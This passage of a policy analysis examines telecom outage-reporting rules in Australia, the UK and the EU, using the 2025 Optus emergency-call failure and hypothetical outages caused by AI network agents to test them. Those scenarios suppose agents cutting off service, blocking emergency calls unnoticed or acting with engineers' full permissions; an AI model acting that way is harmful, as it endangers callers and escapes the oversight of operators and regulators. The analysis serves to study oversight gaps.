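When Nokia locked the gateway, ordinary calls failed briefly and then reconnected through other gateways. Each emergency call needed a new registration attempt, and the phone determined whether that attempt used another gateway, radio technology or operator. Phones are supposed to "camp on" to a competitor's network if their own cannot carry an emergency call. Of 605 callers, only 66 got through that way, and another 84 got through by a different route within Optus.

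One reason may have been a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for an alternative. Optus had cut it from 600 to 10 seconds to help certain Google phones retry failed emergency calls. Other Australian operators used 150 to 600 seconds. An AI system that tuned such a setting to fix one measured problem could create the same kind of weakness, which would appear only when a gateway failed.

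Schott attributed the mistakes to "a lack of care about a critical service". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post, criticizes the review for never explaining why Nokia chose the old procedure, and says the engineer who did the work followed that procedure correctly. If an AI agent had chosen the procedure, a review would also need to explain why.

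### What Optus knew and when it told the authorities

Optus gave a Senate inquiry the following timeline. The regulator is the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA).

| Time (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September, 12:17 AM | Nokia starts to lock the gateway, and the first emergency call fails a minute later |
| Next half hour | Nokia and Optus each open a ticket about possible call failures |
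| 10:13 AM | The first of at least five customers tells Optus's call centre that 000 is not working |
| 1:15 PM | The South Australian Ambulance Service warns Optus |
| 1:51 PM | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:31 PM | The last emergency call fails, and Nokia unlocks the exchange |
| 2:34 PM | Optus confirms the repair and phones ACMA |
| About 2:51 PM | Optus tells the communications department that 10 calls may have failed |
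| 7:50 PM | Optus finds 100 affected customers |
| After 11:06 PM | Optus finds another 524 who may have been affected |
| 19 September, 2:36 PM | Optus tells ACMA about the deaths |

Optus sent its first notice quickly once it had recognised the failure, but it badly underestimated the number of calls, reporting 10 when the final count was 455. Customers had told Optus staff about two deaths by about 9 PM on the first day, yet ACMA did not hear of any deaths for more than 17 hours.

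The notices also had basic errors. SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports that the department had changed its address for outage notices a week earlier. An email to Telstra misdated the repair to the following day. Telstra needed accurate information because it answers all 000 calls under a government contract.

### How averages hide a failure

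After the change, Optus saw that ordinary calls were connecting and saw nothing concerning in national call volumes, according to a company statement in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-090 documents released*. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so failures in individual states did not stand out.

Telstra did not notice the failure either. It answers an average of 32,000 emergency calls a day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. That is about 1,333 an hour if the calls are spread evenly, and the Optus fault removed about 33 of them. Even if calls arrived at random, the hourly total would typically vary by about 37 (the square root of 1,333), so the loss in any one hour was smaller than ordinary variation.

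The fault looks very different depending on what the monitor measures.

| Measurement over 14 hours | Expected calls | Share lost to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All calls on a network that carries 22 million a day | 12.8 million | 0.004% |
| All emergency calls answered in Australia | 18,700 | 2.4% |
| Emergency callers on the affected part of Optus's network | 605 | 75% |

The first row is an illustration, because Optus's total is not public. It assumes a network about a third as busy as Telstra's. Information Age's *Telstra erupts over misleading Triple Zero survey* reports that Telstra carries around 65 million successful voice calls a day. If 1% of calls on the assumed network normally failed, the fault would raise the rate to about 1.004%. An AI monitor trained on network-wide failure rates would probably treat that as normal.

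More detailed data would help only if it included the failed calls. When Optus asked Nokia for a list of them, Nokia's data for the exchange showed none, because the calls had not reached the part of the core that usually produces the records. A model trained on those records could have calculated a perfect success rate because the failed calls were missing.

Averages explain only part of the delay, because some alarms did work. Nokia dismissed an early alert as a side effect of the upgrade. Optus asked whether a later alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated. Staff also missed the rise in call failures shown by checks after the upgrade. An AI monitor trained on engineers' past decisions could likewise learn to ignore alarms during maintenance.

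Better automation could also have shortened the failure. The Edge Singapore reports that the Schott review found Optus lacked automated safeguards that should have detected the problem within minutes. Regular test calls from each state would be one such safeguard. If test phones had the same 25% chance of connecting as real callers, three independent calls from the affected area would all have connected, and so missed the problem, only about 1.5% of the time.

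### The rules that followed the 2023 outage

Australia introduced many of its current rules in response to an earlier Optus failure. On 8 November 2023, about 10 million customers lost service, some for up to 12 hours. Davis (2024), in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*, reports that around 2,700 emergency calls failed, more than the 228 originally counted. Optus companies later paid more than A$12 million in penalties. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review led by Richard Bean.

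ACMA made new emergency-call rules in April 2025, but they did not take effect until 1 November, six weeks after the second failure. Until then, operators had to give notice of a "significant network outage". Optus's chief executive told the Senate that the company had done so, according to The New Daily's *Optus grilled on outage* (2025).

ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Amendment Determination 2025 (No. 1)* (2025) replaced that term with "major outage", an unplanned outage that leaves a user "unable to establish and maintain" a service. It must affect at least 100,000 services, or all of an operator's services in a state or territory, and last or be expected to last more than 60 minutes. A "significant local outage" has lower thresholds for users outside the major cities, such as 250 services for more than three hours in remote areas.

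If a significant or major outage affects emergency calls, the network operator must tell ACMA, the emergency services and several other bodies about its scale, location and likely cause. The operator must update them at least every six hours on the first day. After a major outage, it has 45 days to send ACMA and the department a written report on the cause, the number of failed emergency calls it could identify and its plan to prevent a similar outage. Operators must also keep customers informed and, since 30 June 2026, publish registers of their outages, according to ACMA's *Rules for significant and major outages*.

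To keep emergency calls working, an operator must also "wilt" any base station that has lost all connection to the core network and cannot carry emergency calls. Wilting prevents phones from connecting to the station, so that they look for another network. The rule addresses the problem that left some AT&T customers stuck on its network in 2024, but it would not have helped Optus customers in 2025 because Optus's base stations still carried ordinary calls.

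Operators must also take reasonable steps to test emergency calls, including whether phones can camp on to other networks. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* describes a code that requires tests of phones and networks every six months.

Critical Comms' *ACMA approves new rules to strengthen Triple Zero* reports that an industry code requires operators to thoroughly test proposed changes that may affect emergency calls. This is a more useful constraint on AI, but it depends on someone first recognising that a change could affect those calls, and Nokia's staff had rated their change "no impact".

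The determination also requires six months' notice of a significant change that will "fundamentally and adversely" alter how a network carries emergency calls. Its examples include closing an old generation of mobile technology. Giving an AI agent control of call routing would probably not require notice, because the operator would expect the agent to improve service.

### The custodian and the court case

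The Bean review also led to a Triple Zero Custodian, an office in the communications department that oversees the whole emergency-call system. It began work in March 2025 and gained legal powers on 31 October. It can request information before anything fails, so it could ask operators which AI systems can change emergency-call routing. In its first progress report, the Triple Zero Custodian (2026) says it has asked operators how they test their networks before and after changes.

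The law that gave the Custodian its powers also raised the maximum penalties. By July 2026, when Telstra had a major outage, an operator could face penalties of up to A$30 million for emergency-call failures, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*.

That month, ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court over the 2025 failure. It alleges 1,005 contraventions of duties to give callers access to the emergency service and carry their calls to the right place. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, or about A$251 million in total, though the court could impose far less. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have given judgment.

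These duties apply to each call, regardless of how many users an outage affects or how long it lasts. They are also the strongest legal constraint on an AI agent in this case, because an operator could be liable for every emergency call the agent blocked. The duties have an exception for matters beyond the operator's control. ACMA sued Optus even though Optus had used a contractor, but an unannounced change to a supplier's AI model could test how far the exception extends.

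### The three test events in Australia

Australia's roughly 27 million people make an average of 32,000 emergency calls a day. At that rate, even the short outage would probably affect someone who needed help.

| Event | Major outage? | Emergency calls expected from affected users |
|---|---|---|
| Long outage | Yes | About 300 in three hours |
| Short outage | No, unless the operator expected it to exceed 60 minutes | About four in 12 minutes |
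| Slow degradation | No, because users can still connect | About 1,400 in two months, which should still connect |

The long outage would require the 45-day report only if it affected emergency calls. If 2 million people lost mobile data but could still make calls, the operator would have to inform customers but would not have to send ACMA this report. The operator could be liable for the four failed calls in the short outage without having to report on the change that caused them.

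The 2025 Optus failure is harder to classify under the new definition. It lasted long enough to qualify and probably put more than 100,000 services at risk, but most of those customers could still make ordinary calls. An operator could argue that these customers had not lost the ability to "establish and maintain" a service. The Custodian has examined gaps in the notification rules for failures that affect only 000, and gave operators a separate protocol for such failures in December 2025.

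### A threshold based on the lost function

A clearer rule would require a report whenever a vital function stopped working in any state for more than a few minutes, regardless of how many customers could still make other calls. It would cover the Optus failure without a debate over the meaning of "service", and it would also cover the short outage if emergency calls failed.

Speed of repair would also matter less. The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026) describes another Optus failure, which lasted 76 minutes on 11 September 2026. The failure blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). If Optus had expected and achieved a repair within an hour, this would not have been a major outage, even if dozens of emergency calls had failed.

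One failed emergency call can reveal a wider fault. In September 2025, a customer of the operator TPG could not reach 000 from a Samsung phone, although TPG had detected no outage. According to the Triple Zero Custodian's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026), the resulting inquiries uncovered a software problem in older Samsung models. An update could not fix about 49,000 of the affected phones.

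However, a duty to report every unsuccessful call would produce too many reports. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025 and operators answered 11.7 million, which leaves almost 8,000 unanswered calls a day. Most of these were misdials or callers who hung up. The threshold would need to combine the number of network failures with the share of calls affected. In Telstra's July 2026 outage, 604 emergency calls failed to connect at the first attempt. That is more than the 455 callers Optus cut off, but EFTM (2026) reports that the 604 calls were only 1% of the total.

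A reporting threshold based on the loss of a function also depends on someone detecting the loss. An AI agent could disable emergency calls in a remote area for 20 minutes at night, when nobody happened to call, and only a test call would reveal the failure. Regulators would also have to decide in advance which functions are vital. A list limited to emergency calls would miss a fault that stopped card payments or hospital data links, and slow degradation would still fall outside the rule.

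A report under such a rule could still omit an AI agent's role, because the description "firewall isolated without traffic diversion" would be accurate whether a person or the agent had chosen the procedure.

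## The United Kingdom's duty to report security compromises

The slow degradation falls outside the outage rules of the United States, Canada and Australia, but UK law could cover it. The Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, requires telecom providers to guard against "security compromises" and report the significant ones. The term includes anything that compromises the "availability, performance or functionality" of a network or service, whether or not an attacker is involved. It therefore covers an AI radio controller lowering speeds by 40% as well as a hacker shutting down a switch.

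### The duties in the Act

The main duties appear in Ofcom's *Draft Revised General statement of policy under section 105Y*, guidance that the UK regulator put out for consultation in May 2026.

| Section | What a provider must do |
|---|---|
| 105A | Take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify and reduce the risk of compromises, and to prepare for them |
| 105C | Take similar measures to prevent harm from a compromise that has occurred, and to remedy or limit its effects |
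| 105J | Tell users who could suffer harm about a significant risk of a compromise, and what they can do about it |
| 105K | Tell Ofcom about a compromise that significantly affects the network or service, as soon as reasonably practicable |

Section 105K also covers near misses, but only those that involve unauthorised access. If an intruder briefly took control of an operator's AI agent and could have used it to cause a serious outage, the operator would have to report the intrusion even if nothing failed. It would not have to report a bad decision by the agent that nearly caused the same outage if a rollback prevented any significant effect.

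The duty to inform users covers risks, so it would rarely lead a provider to explain an outage that had already ended. Providers also seem to rarely notify users under it. In its security report for October 2024 to October 2025, Ofcom (2026) said it knew of no provider that had informed users under this duty or should have done so.

### When a failure is significant

Under the Act, a provider judges significance by how long the effect lasts, how many users it reaches, the size and location of the affected area, and how much it disrupts users' activities. The long outage is clearly significant. A provider could argue either way about the short outage and the slow degradation. The short outage affects many people very briefly, while the degradation lasts two months but leaves most users able to do what they did before.

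Ofcom's guidance expresses these factors as numbers. According to CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026), each mobile operator reports what it considers a "major service failure" under the 2022 version, and Ofcom believes this has made reporting inconsistent. The May 2026 draft would replace the operators' own definitions with common criteria, and an incident that met any one of them would be reportable.

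| Mobile customers or sites affected | Minimum duration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 customers, or 25% of the provider's customers | 8 hours |
| 100,000 customers | None |
| 25 cell sites | 2 hours |
| 150 cell sites | None |
| One rural cell site | 8 hours |

The cell-site criteria apply only to companies that run their own mobile networks. They are useful for radio faults because an operator knows immediately which sites have failed but may have to estimate how many people were using them.

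Ofcom proposed the rural criterion because the loss of one site can leave a whole community without mobile coverage. The criterion would also reveal some automation errors that cause only small outages. Suppose an AI energy-saving system switched off a rural site serving 300 people at 10 PM and failed to restart it until 6 AM. The outage would total 144,000 user-minutes, less than a sixth of the US threshold, but the operator would still have to report it.

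Another proposal would expose recurring errors by requiring providers to combine repeated failures that affect the same services in the same area within four weeks. If a faulty agent disconnected 12,000 customers in one town for 30 minutes on 16 nights, the total would reach eight hours and the operator would have to report it, even though each failure would be too short to report on its own.

Ofcom expected to publish its final statement in autumn 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so, which leaves the 2022 guidance in place.

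### The three test events under the draft guidance

Ofcom would base reporting deadlines mainly on user-hours, each equal to 60 user-minutes. A failure would count as "critical" at 1.5 million user-hours, half the present threshold. The provider should then notify Ofcom, usually within three hours of learning of the failure, and send a full report within 72 hours.

| Event, on a mobile network | Security compromise? | Meets the draft thresholds? | Deadline |
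|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | Yes | Yes, with 6 million user-hours | 3 hours, then 72 hours |
| Short outage | Yes | Yes, because it affects more than 100,000 customers | Possibly the monthly report |
| Slow degradation | Yes | No, because the service still works | None, unless its effect is significant |

The operator would have to report the short outage because of its size alone, even though it lasted less than the 30 minutes that the US rules require. At 80,000 user-hours, the operator could include it in the monthly report, due by the second Monday of the following month. However, the draft treats any failure that attracts local, national or trade media coverage as critical, so a short article on a technology website could reduce the deadline from weeks to hours. The number of cell sites could also make the report more urgent. If the 400,000 users were broadband customers instead,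 the operator would have to report the outage if its network provided access to emergency services, and otherwise only if the failure lasted an hour.

The slow degradation misses the draft's thresholds, even though it affects twice the required 10,000 customers and lasts 180 times as long as the eight-hour minimum. The draft counts a customer as affected only if the "main functions" of the service are unavailable, and a connection of 60 megabits per second still works. If Ofcom counted these customers, the total would be 28.8 million user-hours, 19 times the critical level, and the event would rank among the most serious of the year.

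Ofcom reminds providers that the Act requires them to report any compromise with a significant effect, even if it does not meet the thresholds. This makes the United Kingdom the first of the four countries where an operator might have to report the slow degradation, but the operator would have to notice it and then volunteer that it was serious.

Ofcom's reporting thresholds have excluded important failures before. In 2023, it changed the thresholds for internet infrastructure under a separate set of rules (Ofcom, 2023). Several outages had gone unreported because they were too small, although Ofcom believed they could have significantly affected essential services, according to TelecomLead's *Ofcom sets stricter rules for reporting network incidents*.

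The draft relies much less on numerical thresholds for emergency calls. A provider must report any compromise of the systems that connect these calls if it reduces the usual ability to answer or route them. This rule would cover a failure like the one at Optus, where ordinary calls continued.

### What the report would reveal about AI

Under the draft, providers should report the cause of a failure, explain how they first detected it, give a timeline, describe the repair and name any third party that contributed. They should also list the affected cell sites by unique identifier. Mobile operators would send Ofcom a monthly list of their radio cells so that it could map each failure. If one AI controller managed a cluster of sites that kept failing, Ofcom might notice the pattern on the map.

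The root-cause field is less promising. Ofcom's examples for failures other than cyberattacks include human error, "change related", software faults and misconfiguration. An operator could report an AI agent's faulty change under any of the last three without mentioning the agent.

Where possible, providers should also say whether the failure affected a "security critical function" or a "network oversight function". The first is a function likely to have a material impact on all or a large part of the network, and the second is a component that oversees and controls such functions. The government's revised security code treats automation as likely to be both, so an operator whose automation platform crashed would probably have to mention it. But if the platform worked normally and sent a bad command to a router, the operator could list only the router as affected.

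Ofcom can also require a provider to collect or keep security information that it would not otherwise hold, which could include an agent's instructions, commands and model version. Ofcom could use this power before an outage, when the records would still be easy to save. Under the draft, providers should keep data on reported failures for at least 13 months after the failures are resolved, but this would not preserve the logs of near misses that nobody had to report.

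Most of this information would stay with the regulator. The Act restricts the disclosure of information about individual businesses, and Ofcom publishes annual summaries. But Ofcom can warn other companies about certain compromises and suggest technical measures. These warnings matter because Ericsson and Nokia dominate the supply of mobile core equipment in the United Kingdom, and Ofcom has said that a design fault in a key product could affect several operators. If one operator's report named a supplier's faulty agent, Ofcom could alert the others before they failed too.

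### Why fewer reports do not prove better reliability

Ofcom received 616 reports of resilience failures (those without a malicious cause) between October 2024 and September 2025, down from 1,518 the year before. Reports of cyber incidents rose from eight to nine.

Ofcom attributes a significant part of the 59% fall in resilience reports to the move from the old copper telephone network to internet-based calls. Faults on the copper network now affect fewer customers and more often fall below the reporting thresholds. Providers also told Ofcom that their networks had become more reliable, but some had changed the internal categories they use to decide which incidents to consider reporting. The number of reports could therefore have fallen sharply even if equipment had failed just as often.

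CMS expects the new mobile criteria to increase the number of reportable incidents, so a rise after they take effect would not prove that networks had become less reliable or that AI had caused the increase.

The causes are also incomplete.

| Primary cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 275 | 45% |
| None given | 154 | 25% |
| Damaged or faulty cable | 65 | 10% |
| Loss or surge of power | 60 | 10% |
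| Flawed design, policy or procedure | 17 | 3% |
| Software fault not linked to a change | 12 | 2% |
| Bad software change | 6 | 1% |
| Anything else | 27 | 4% |

Most of the 154 reports that give no cause concern smaller incidents that ended automatically or after a remote reset, for which Ofcom does not require detailed analysis. If only 5% of them began with a faulty software change, the true number of such failures would be about 14 instead of six. As operators assign more repairs to AI agents, this category could grow and would hide cases in which an agent repaired damage that it or another agent had caused.

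### Automation in the revised security code

A separate code of practice explains how larger providers can meet their duties to prevent compromises. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) adds guidance on automation and refers to official principles for securing machine learning. Ministers put the draft before Parliament in June 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2026) advised operators to expect it to take effect around mid-July unless either House objected.

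Under the revised code, providers must consider which activities are suitable for automation. They should review changes to scripts and configurations, limit the software's permissions, and consider how easily they could roll back a failed change or return to manual work. Every automated process must also have a named owner. These measures are sensible for AI agents, but a provider could find that a rollback would be hard and still go ahead.

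Classifying automation as a critical or oversight function has firmer consequences. Providers should monitor changes to oversight functions in real time and introduce security updates to them in phases. Under another part of the code, providers should control all updates, which would help with a supplier that changes its AI model without notice. By December 2029, they should also use software accounts that are dedicated to one task and not tied to a person. The AWS tools in the Kiro dispute reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using them.

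Only one of the code's specific measures covers automation. It requires providers to use trusted and validated data and software, and to check that the outputs are as expected. The controller in the slow degradation could pass that check because it was still meeting its speed target.

Some companies told the UK government that a single measure was too vague for anyone to monitor compliance. Others feared that providers would have to treat minor tools as critical. In its *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026), the government narrowed the classification to automation that materially affects the network. It declined to add measures after the consultation, preferring to let providers apply the guidance to suit their own networks.

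### How Ofcom enforced the duty against BT

On 25 June 2023, BT's system for handling 999 emergency calls failed, and the disruption lasted more than ten hours. Nearly 14,000 call attempts did not get through. An error in a configuration file caused the failure, and nothing suggests that AI was involved. The first attempt to switch to the backup system failed because the instructions were poor and staff did not know the procedure well, and this made the disruption worse.

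Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in July 2024 because, as it later summarised the case, BT had failed to take appropriate and proportionate measures to prepare for compromises of its emergency-call service. Ofcom did not need a rule about configuration files or backup instructions to bring this case. If an AI agent had written the faulty configuration file, Ofcom could have brought the same case on much the same evidence, without proving that the agent was defective or that BT should never have used it.

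Broad duties can also apply before anything fails. Providers must review their security risks in writing at least once every 12 months. *Ofcom UK probe O2 Business over missing security compromise assessments* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into Daisy Communications on 27 November because the company could not supply its assessments for 2024 and 2025. Ofcom has not alleged a cyberattack or yet decided whether Daisy broke the rules. The same duty gives Ofcom a reason to ask for an operator's assessment of an AI agent before the agent causes an outage, and an assessment that ignored an agent with control of the core network would be hard to defend.

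Ofcom can fine a provider up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaching a security duty, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues. It also uses other rules. It began investigating Vonage partly under the security duties but fined the company £700,000 under a separate condition, which requires providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available.

### Flexibility and uncertainty

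Duties stated as outcomes suit a technology that changes quickly. The US certification rules specified circuits and batteries, and a provider could meet them while an unsupervised agent sent emergency calls to the wrong place. Separate circuits would not be enough for a UK provider in that position, because Ofcom could ask whether its measures were appropriate to the risk from the agent. Under that test, a small company that uses AI to retune a few base stations would not need the same controls as a national operator that lets an agent change its core network.

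An operator may not learn what "appropriate and proportionate" means for an AI agent until Ofcom investigates a failure. The code reduces this uncertainty a little. It is not binding, but Ofcom may require a provider that chooses another method to explain why. Some companies complained that Ofcom's monitoring already pushes them to treat the code as a checklist. If so, they may focus more on the single measure on automation than on the longer list of questions behind it.

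Flexibility is easier to justify for prevention than for reporting. Operators need room to choose their own safeguards because their networks differ, but Ofcom cannot compare their failures if each company decides when poor performance is significant. A company that is unsure also has a reason not to report. Ofcom could keep the broad duty and add a performance threshold, such as a fall in typical speeds of more than 30% for at least 10,000 customers over a week. Operators would have to do some work to exclude falls caused by ordinary changes in demand, but the slow degradation would then be reportable within days, whether or not the operator considered it significant.

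## The European Union's network rules and its AI Act

In the European Union, an outage caused by an AI agent could fall under two laws. The NIS2 Directive requires telecom operators to report serious disruptions, whatever the cause. The AI Act requires suppliers of certain AI systems to report serious harm that those systems cause. After the long outage, in which an agent cuts off 2 million users for three hours, the authorities would almost certainly receive a report under NIS2, but probably not one under the AI Act.

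### Reporting the long outage under NIS2

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, covers providers of every size that offer public telecom networks or services. In October 2024, it replaced the incident rules in the EU's telecom code. Each member state must write the directive into its own law and may add stricter rules.

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, with or without an attacker. The operator must report it if it is "significant", which means that it meets either of these tests:

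- It has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption of the service or financial loss for the operator.
- It has affected, or is capable of affecting, other people or organisations by causing considerable material or non-material damage.

The long outage meets the first test. If it began at noon on a Monday and the operator noticed at once, these deadlines would apply:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
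|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours (noon on Tuesday) | Whether the operator suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Incident notification | 72 hours (noon on Thursday) | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the type of threat or likely root cause, the remedies and any effects in other countries |

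The operator sends these reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to another authority the country has chosen. The recipient should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice on repairs if the operator asks. In the long outage, that advice would come too late, because service would return 21 hours before the first deadline.

The operator does not have to address the cause until the final report, where "configuration error" would be a truthful answer. Filing a report does not by itself increase an operator's liability, so the operator has less reason to hide an agent's mistake. However, the directive does not list such mistakes among the report's required contents.

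Where appropriate, operators must also tell their customers about a significant incident that is likely to affect their service. The authorities can inform the public, or order the operator to do so, if disclosure is in the public interest. NIS2 encourages operators and their suppliers to exchange information voluntarily, including about near misses. These exchanges are probably the fastest way for another operator to hear about a faulty agent.

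NIS2 requires operators to manage their risks before an outage occurs. They must have access-control policies, have procedures for checking whether their safeguards work, and consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. These duties could justify limits on an agent's permissions but, like the UK duty, they leave the choice of limits to the operator.

### Outages that begin at a cloud provider

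NIS2 also covers cloud companies, so it can apply to outages like the AWS failure of October 2025. If an agent at a cloud company caused the long outage by disabling the platform that hosted the operator's core network, the cloud company and the operator might both have to report it.

However, their reports could go to different countries. A telecom operator answers to the authorities wherever it provides service, while a cloud provider answers to those in the country of its main EU establishment. A Spanish operator would report in Spain, but its cloud supplier might report in Ireland. The two countries can exchange reports, but someone would first have to recognise that both reports concerned the same failure.

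The companies may also face different thresholds. NIS2 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to define a significant incident for cloud providers by October 2024, but made a definition for telecom operators optional. Without a common definition, national guidance matters more. One category in the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *NIS2 Notification Guide* (2025) covers suspected malicious events that compromise data, so an agent's faulty change would have to qualify on other grounds.

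### How ENISA records causes

National authorities send summaries of the reports to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 major telecom incidents for that year, the most since ENISA began collecting them in 2012. These incidents were reported in the last annual round under the old telecom code.

| Root cause | Incidents | Share | User-hours lost |
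|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 million |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 million |

Under these headings, the report groups incidents by technical cause, such as a cable cut, a software bug or a faulty software change. Its text does not name AI or automation as a cause.

Faulty software changes are the closest match for an agent's mistake. They contributed to 29 incidents and 524 million lost user-hours, more than any other technical cause. That is about 18 million per incident, twice the average for all incidents. The long outage would cause 6 million lost user-hours.

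ENISA classifies 13 of these 29 incidents as human error and apparently most of the rest as system failure. An agent's faulty change could be classified as either, depending on whether the operator blamed the software or the engineer who gave it permission to act. If agents took over this work from engineers and made as many mistakes, the statistics might show human error falling and system failure rising without showing that AI was the reason.

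A few faulty software changes can also account for most of the user-hours lost in a year. The total fell from 3,906 million in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024, and the hours lost to faulty software changes fell by about 2,200 million, slightly more than the total did. One incident can have several causes, so the figures for different causes overlap. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may have become more resilient, but the decline may be mostly because 2024 had no software failures as large as the worst of 2023.

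Reports under NIS2 now go into a newer database that covers every sector. ENISA lists 1,954 reports for 2025, of which 473 (24%) have an unknown cause. The other main categories are system failure, malicious actions, human error, third-party failure, external events and "other". An outage that began with a supplier's agent might therefore appear as a third-party failure, which would obscure the agent's role even more than "system failure" would.

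The database accepts near misses, which operators may report voluntarily, and it has 89 of them from all sectors for 2025. But according to ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual*, national authorities skip the page that records the root cause when they enter a near miss. If an operator reported that it had stopped an AI agent's dangerous change in time, the authority would have to put the cause in a general description, where it would be hard to count.

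Countries also differ in what they report. By mid-June 2026, only nine had reported an incident that affected another country, and neither France nor Ireland was among them. Lendl (2026), writing for the Austrian response team CERT.at, argues that the EU-wide figures are not yet fit for decision making because nobody has checked whether such differences are real. A category for AI would have the same problem unless every country defined it the same way.

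### When network AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act became law in 2024 and reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people's health, safety or property if it failed.

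An agent that can cut off emergency calls seems to fit that definition. But recital 55, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the Act, describes safety components more narrowly. Under the recital, these components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without them. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre.

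| AI system | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Shuts down overheating equipment in a telephone exchange | Yes |
| Retunes base stations to improve speeds | No, because it performs no safety function and a mistake usually only slows connections |
| Changes routes in the core network | Unclear. A mistake could block emergency calls, but the agent is part of how the network runs |

Oddly, this could mean strict rules for the AI that protects a building full of routers but not for the AI that controls the routers. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. In the final version, the Commission needs to settle whether a telecom agent is a safety component if its failure could cut off emergency calls.

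If the core agent is high-risk, the AI Act requires its supplier, called the provider, to manage the agent's risks, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. An operator that builds its own agent is the provider, while one that buys an agent is the deployer and must assign trained people to oversee it. These duties would constrain an agent much more directly than NIS2 does.

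### Whether a three-hour outage can be irreversible

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities that enforce the Act. A deployer that discovers one must tell the provider and the authorities. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
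- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers must generally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The long outage is certainly serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives disruption of social and economic activities as an example of seriousness, along with an imminent threat to life. But the draft insists that the disruption must also be irreversible, and its examples involve damage that could take years to repair:

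- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- Nobody can reliably restore essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions.
- A critical site, such as a power substation or the landing station of a submarine cable, is permanently out of action.
- A satellite is lost and its replacement will take years.

An outage that engineers repair in three hours by reversing a change does not resemble these. The Rogers outage, which lasted about a day, would probably not qualify either. The result would be different if the agent also erased the operator's customer database and every backup, because restoring service would not bring the records back.

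The draft's examples suggest that a disruption is irreversible when the infrastructure or its records cannot be restored within a reasonable time. If the word also covered lost service, such as a failed call that nobody can go back and connect, every disruption would be irreversible and the word would exclude nothing.

Under the draft, providers would send an initial report if they still don't know after two days whether the damage is permanent. This could help after a fire or an attack that destroyed equipment. After the long outage, however, the network would have been working normally for 45 hours by then, so the provider would have little doubt about whether the damage was permanent.

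The draft quotes AI incident definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD counts any disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure as an AI incident, and requires the disruption to be irreversible only for a "serious AI incident". The long outage is therefore an AI incident under the OECD definition but not a serious incident under the AI Act.

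If someone died because the outage stopped them from calling an ambulance, the provider might also have to report the death, even though the network had recovered. The draft covers indirect causes, but investigators must consider whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. Under this test, investigators of the Optus failure would have had to consider whether an ambulance could have saved each person who died.

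Once an incident is reportable, the AI Act requires more than NIS2 does. The provider must investigate the AI system, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. An operator could still roll back its network at once, but it should save the agent's logs and model version before anyone updates the agent.

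### When the network report replaces the AI report

Article 73 also limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights when the provider of an AI system on the high-risk list already has "equivalent" reporting duties under another EU law. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance treats NIS2 as equivalent for critical infrastructure.

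NIS2 reporting is at least as fast as the AI Act's, since its first deadline comes a day before the AI Act's shortest one. The reports differ much more in their content and in who receives them. A NIS2 report describes what happened to the service and goes to a network security team, while an AI Act report goes to an authority that can order changes to the AI system or remove it from the market. NIS2 also lacks the AI Act's duty to leave the AI system unaltered during an investigation.

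The limit's effect would depend on who supplied the agent. Suppose the long outage led to a death and the agent was high-risk.

| Provider of the agent | NIS2 report | AI Act report of the death |
|---|---|---|
| The telecom operator | From the operator | None, because the operator is subject to NIS2 |
| A software company outside NIS2 | From the operator | From the software company, within 10 days |
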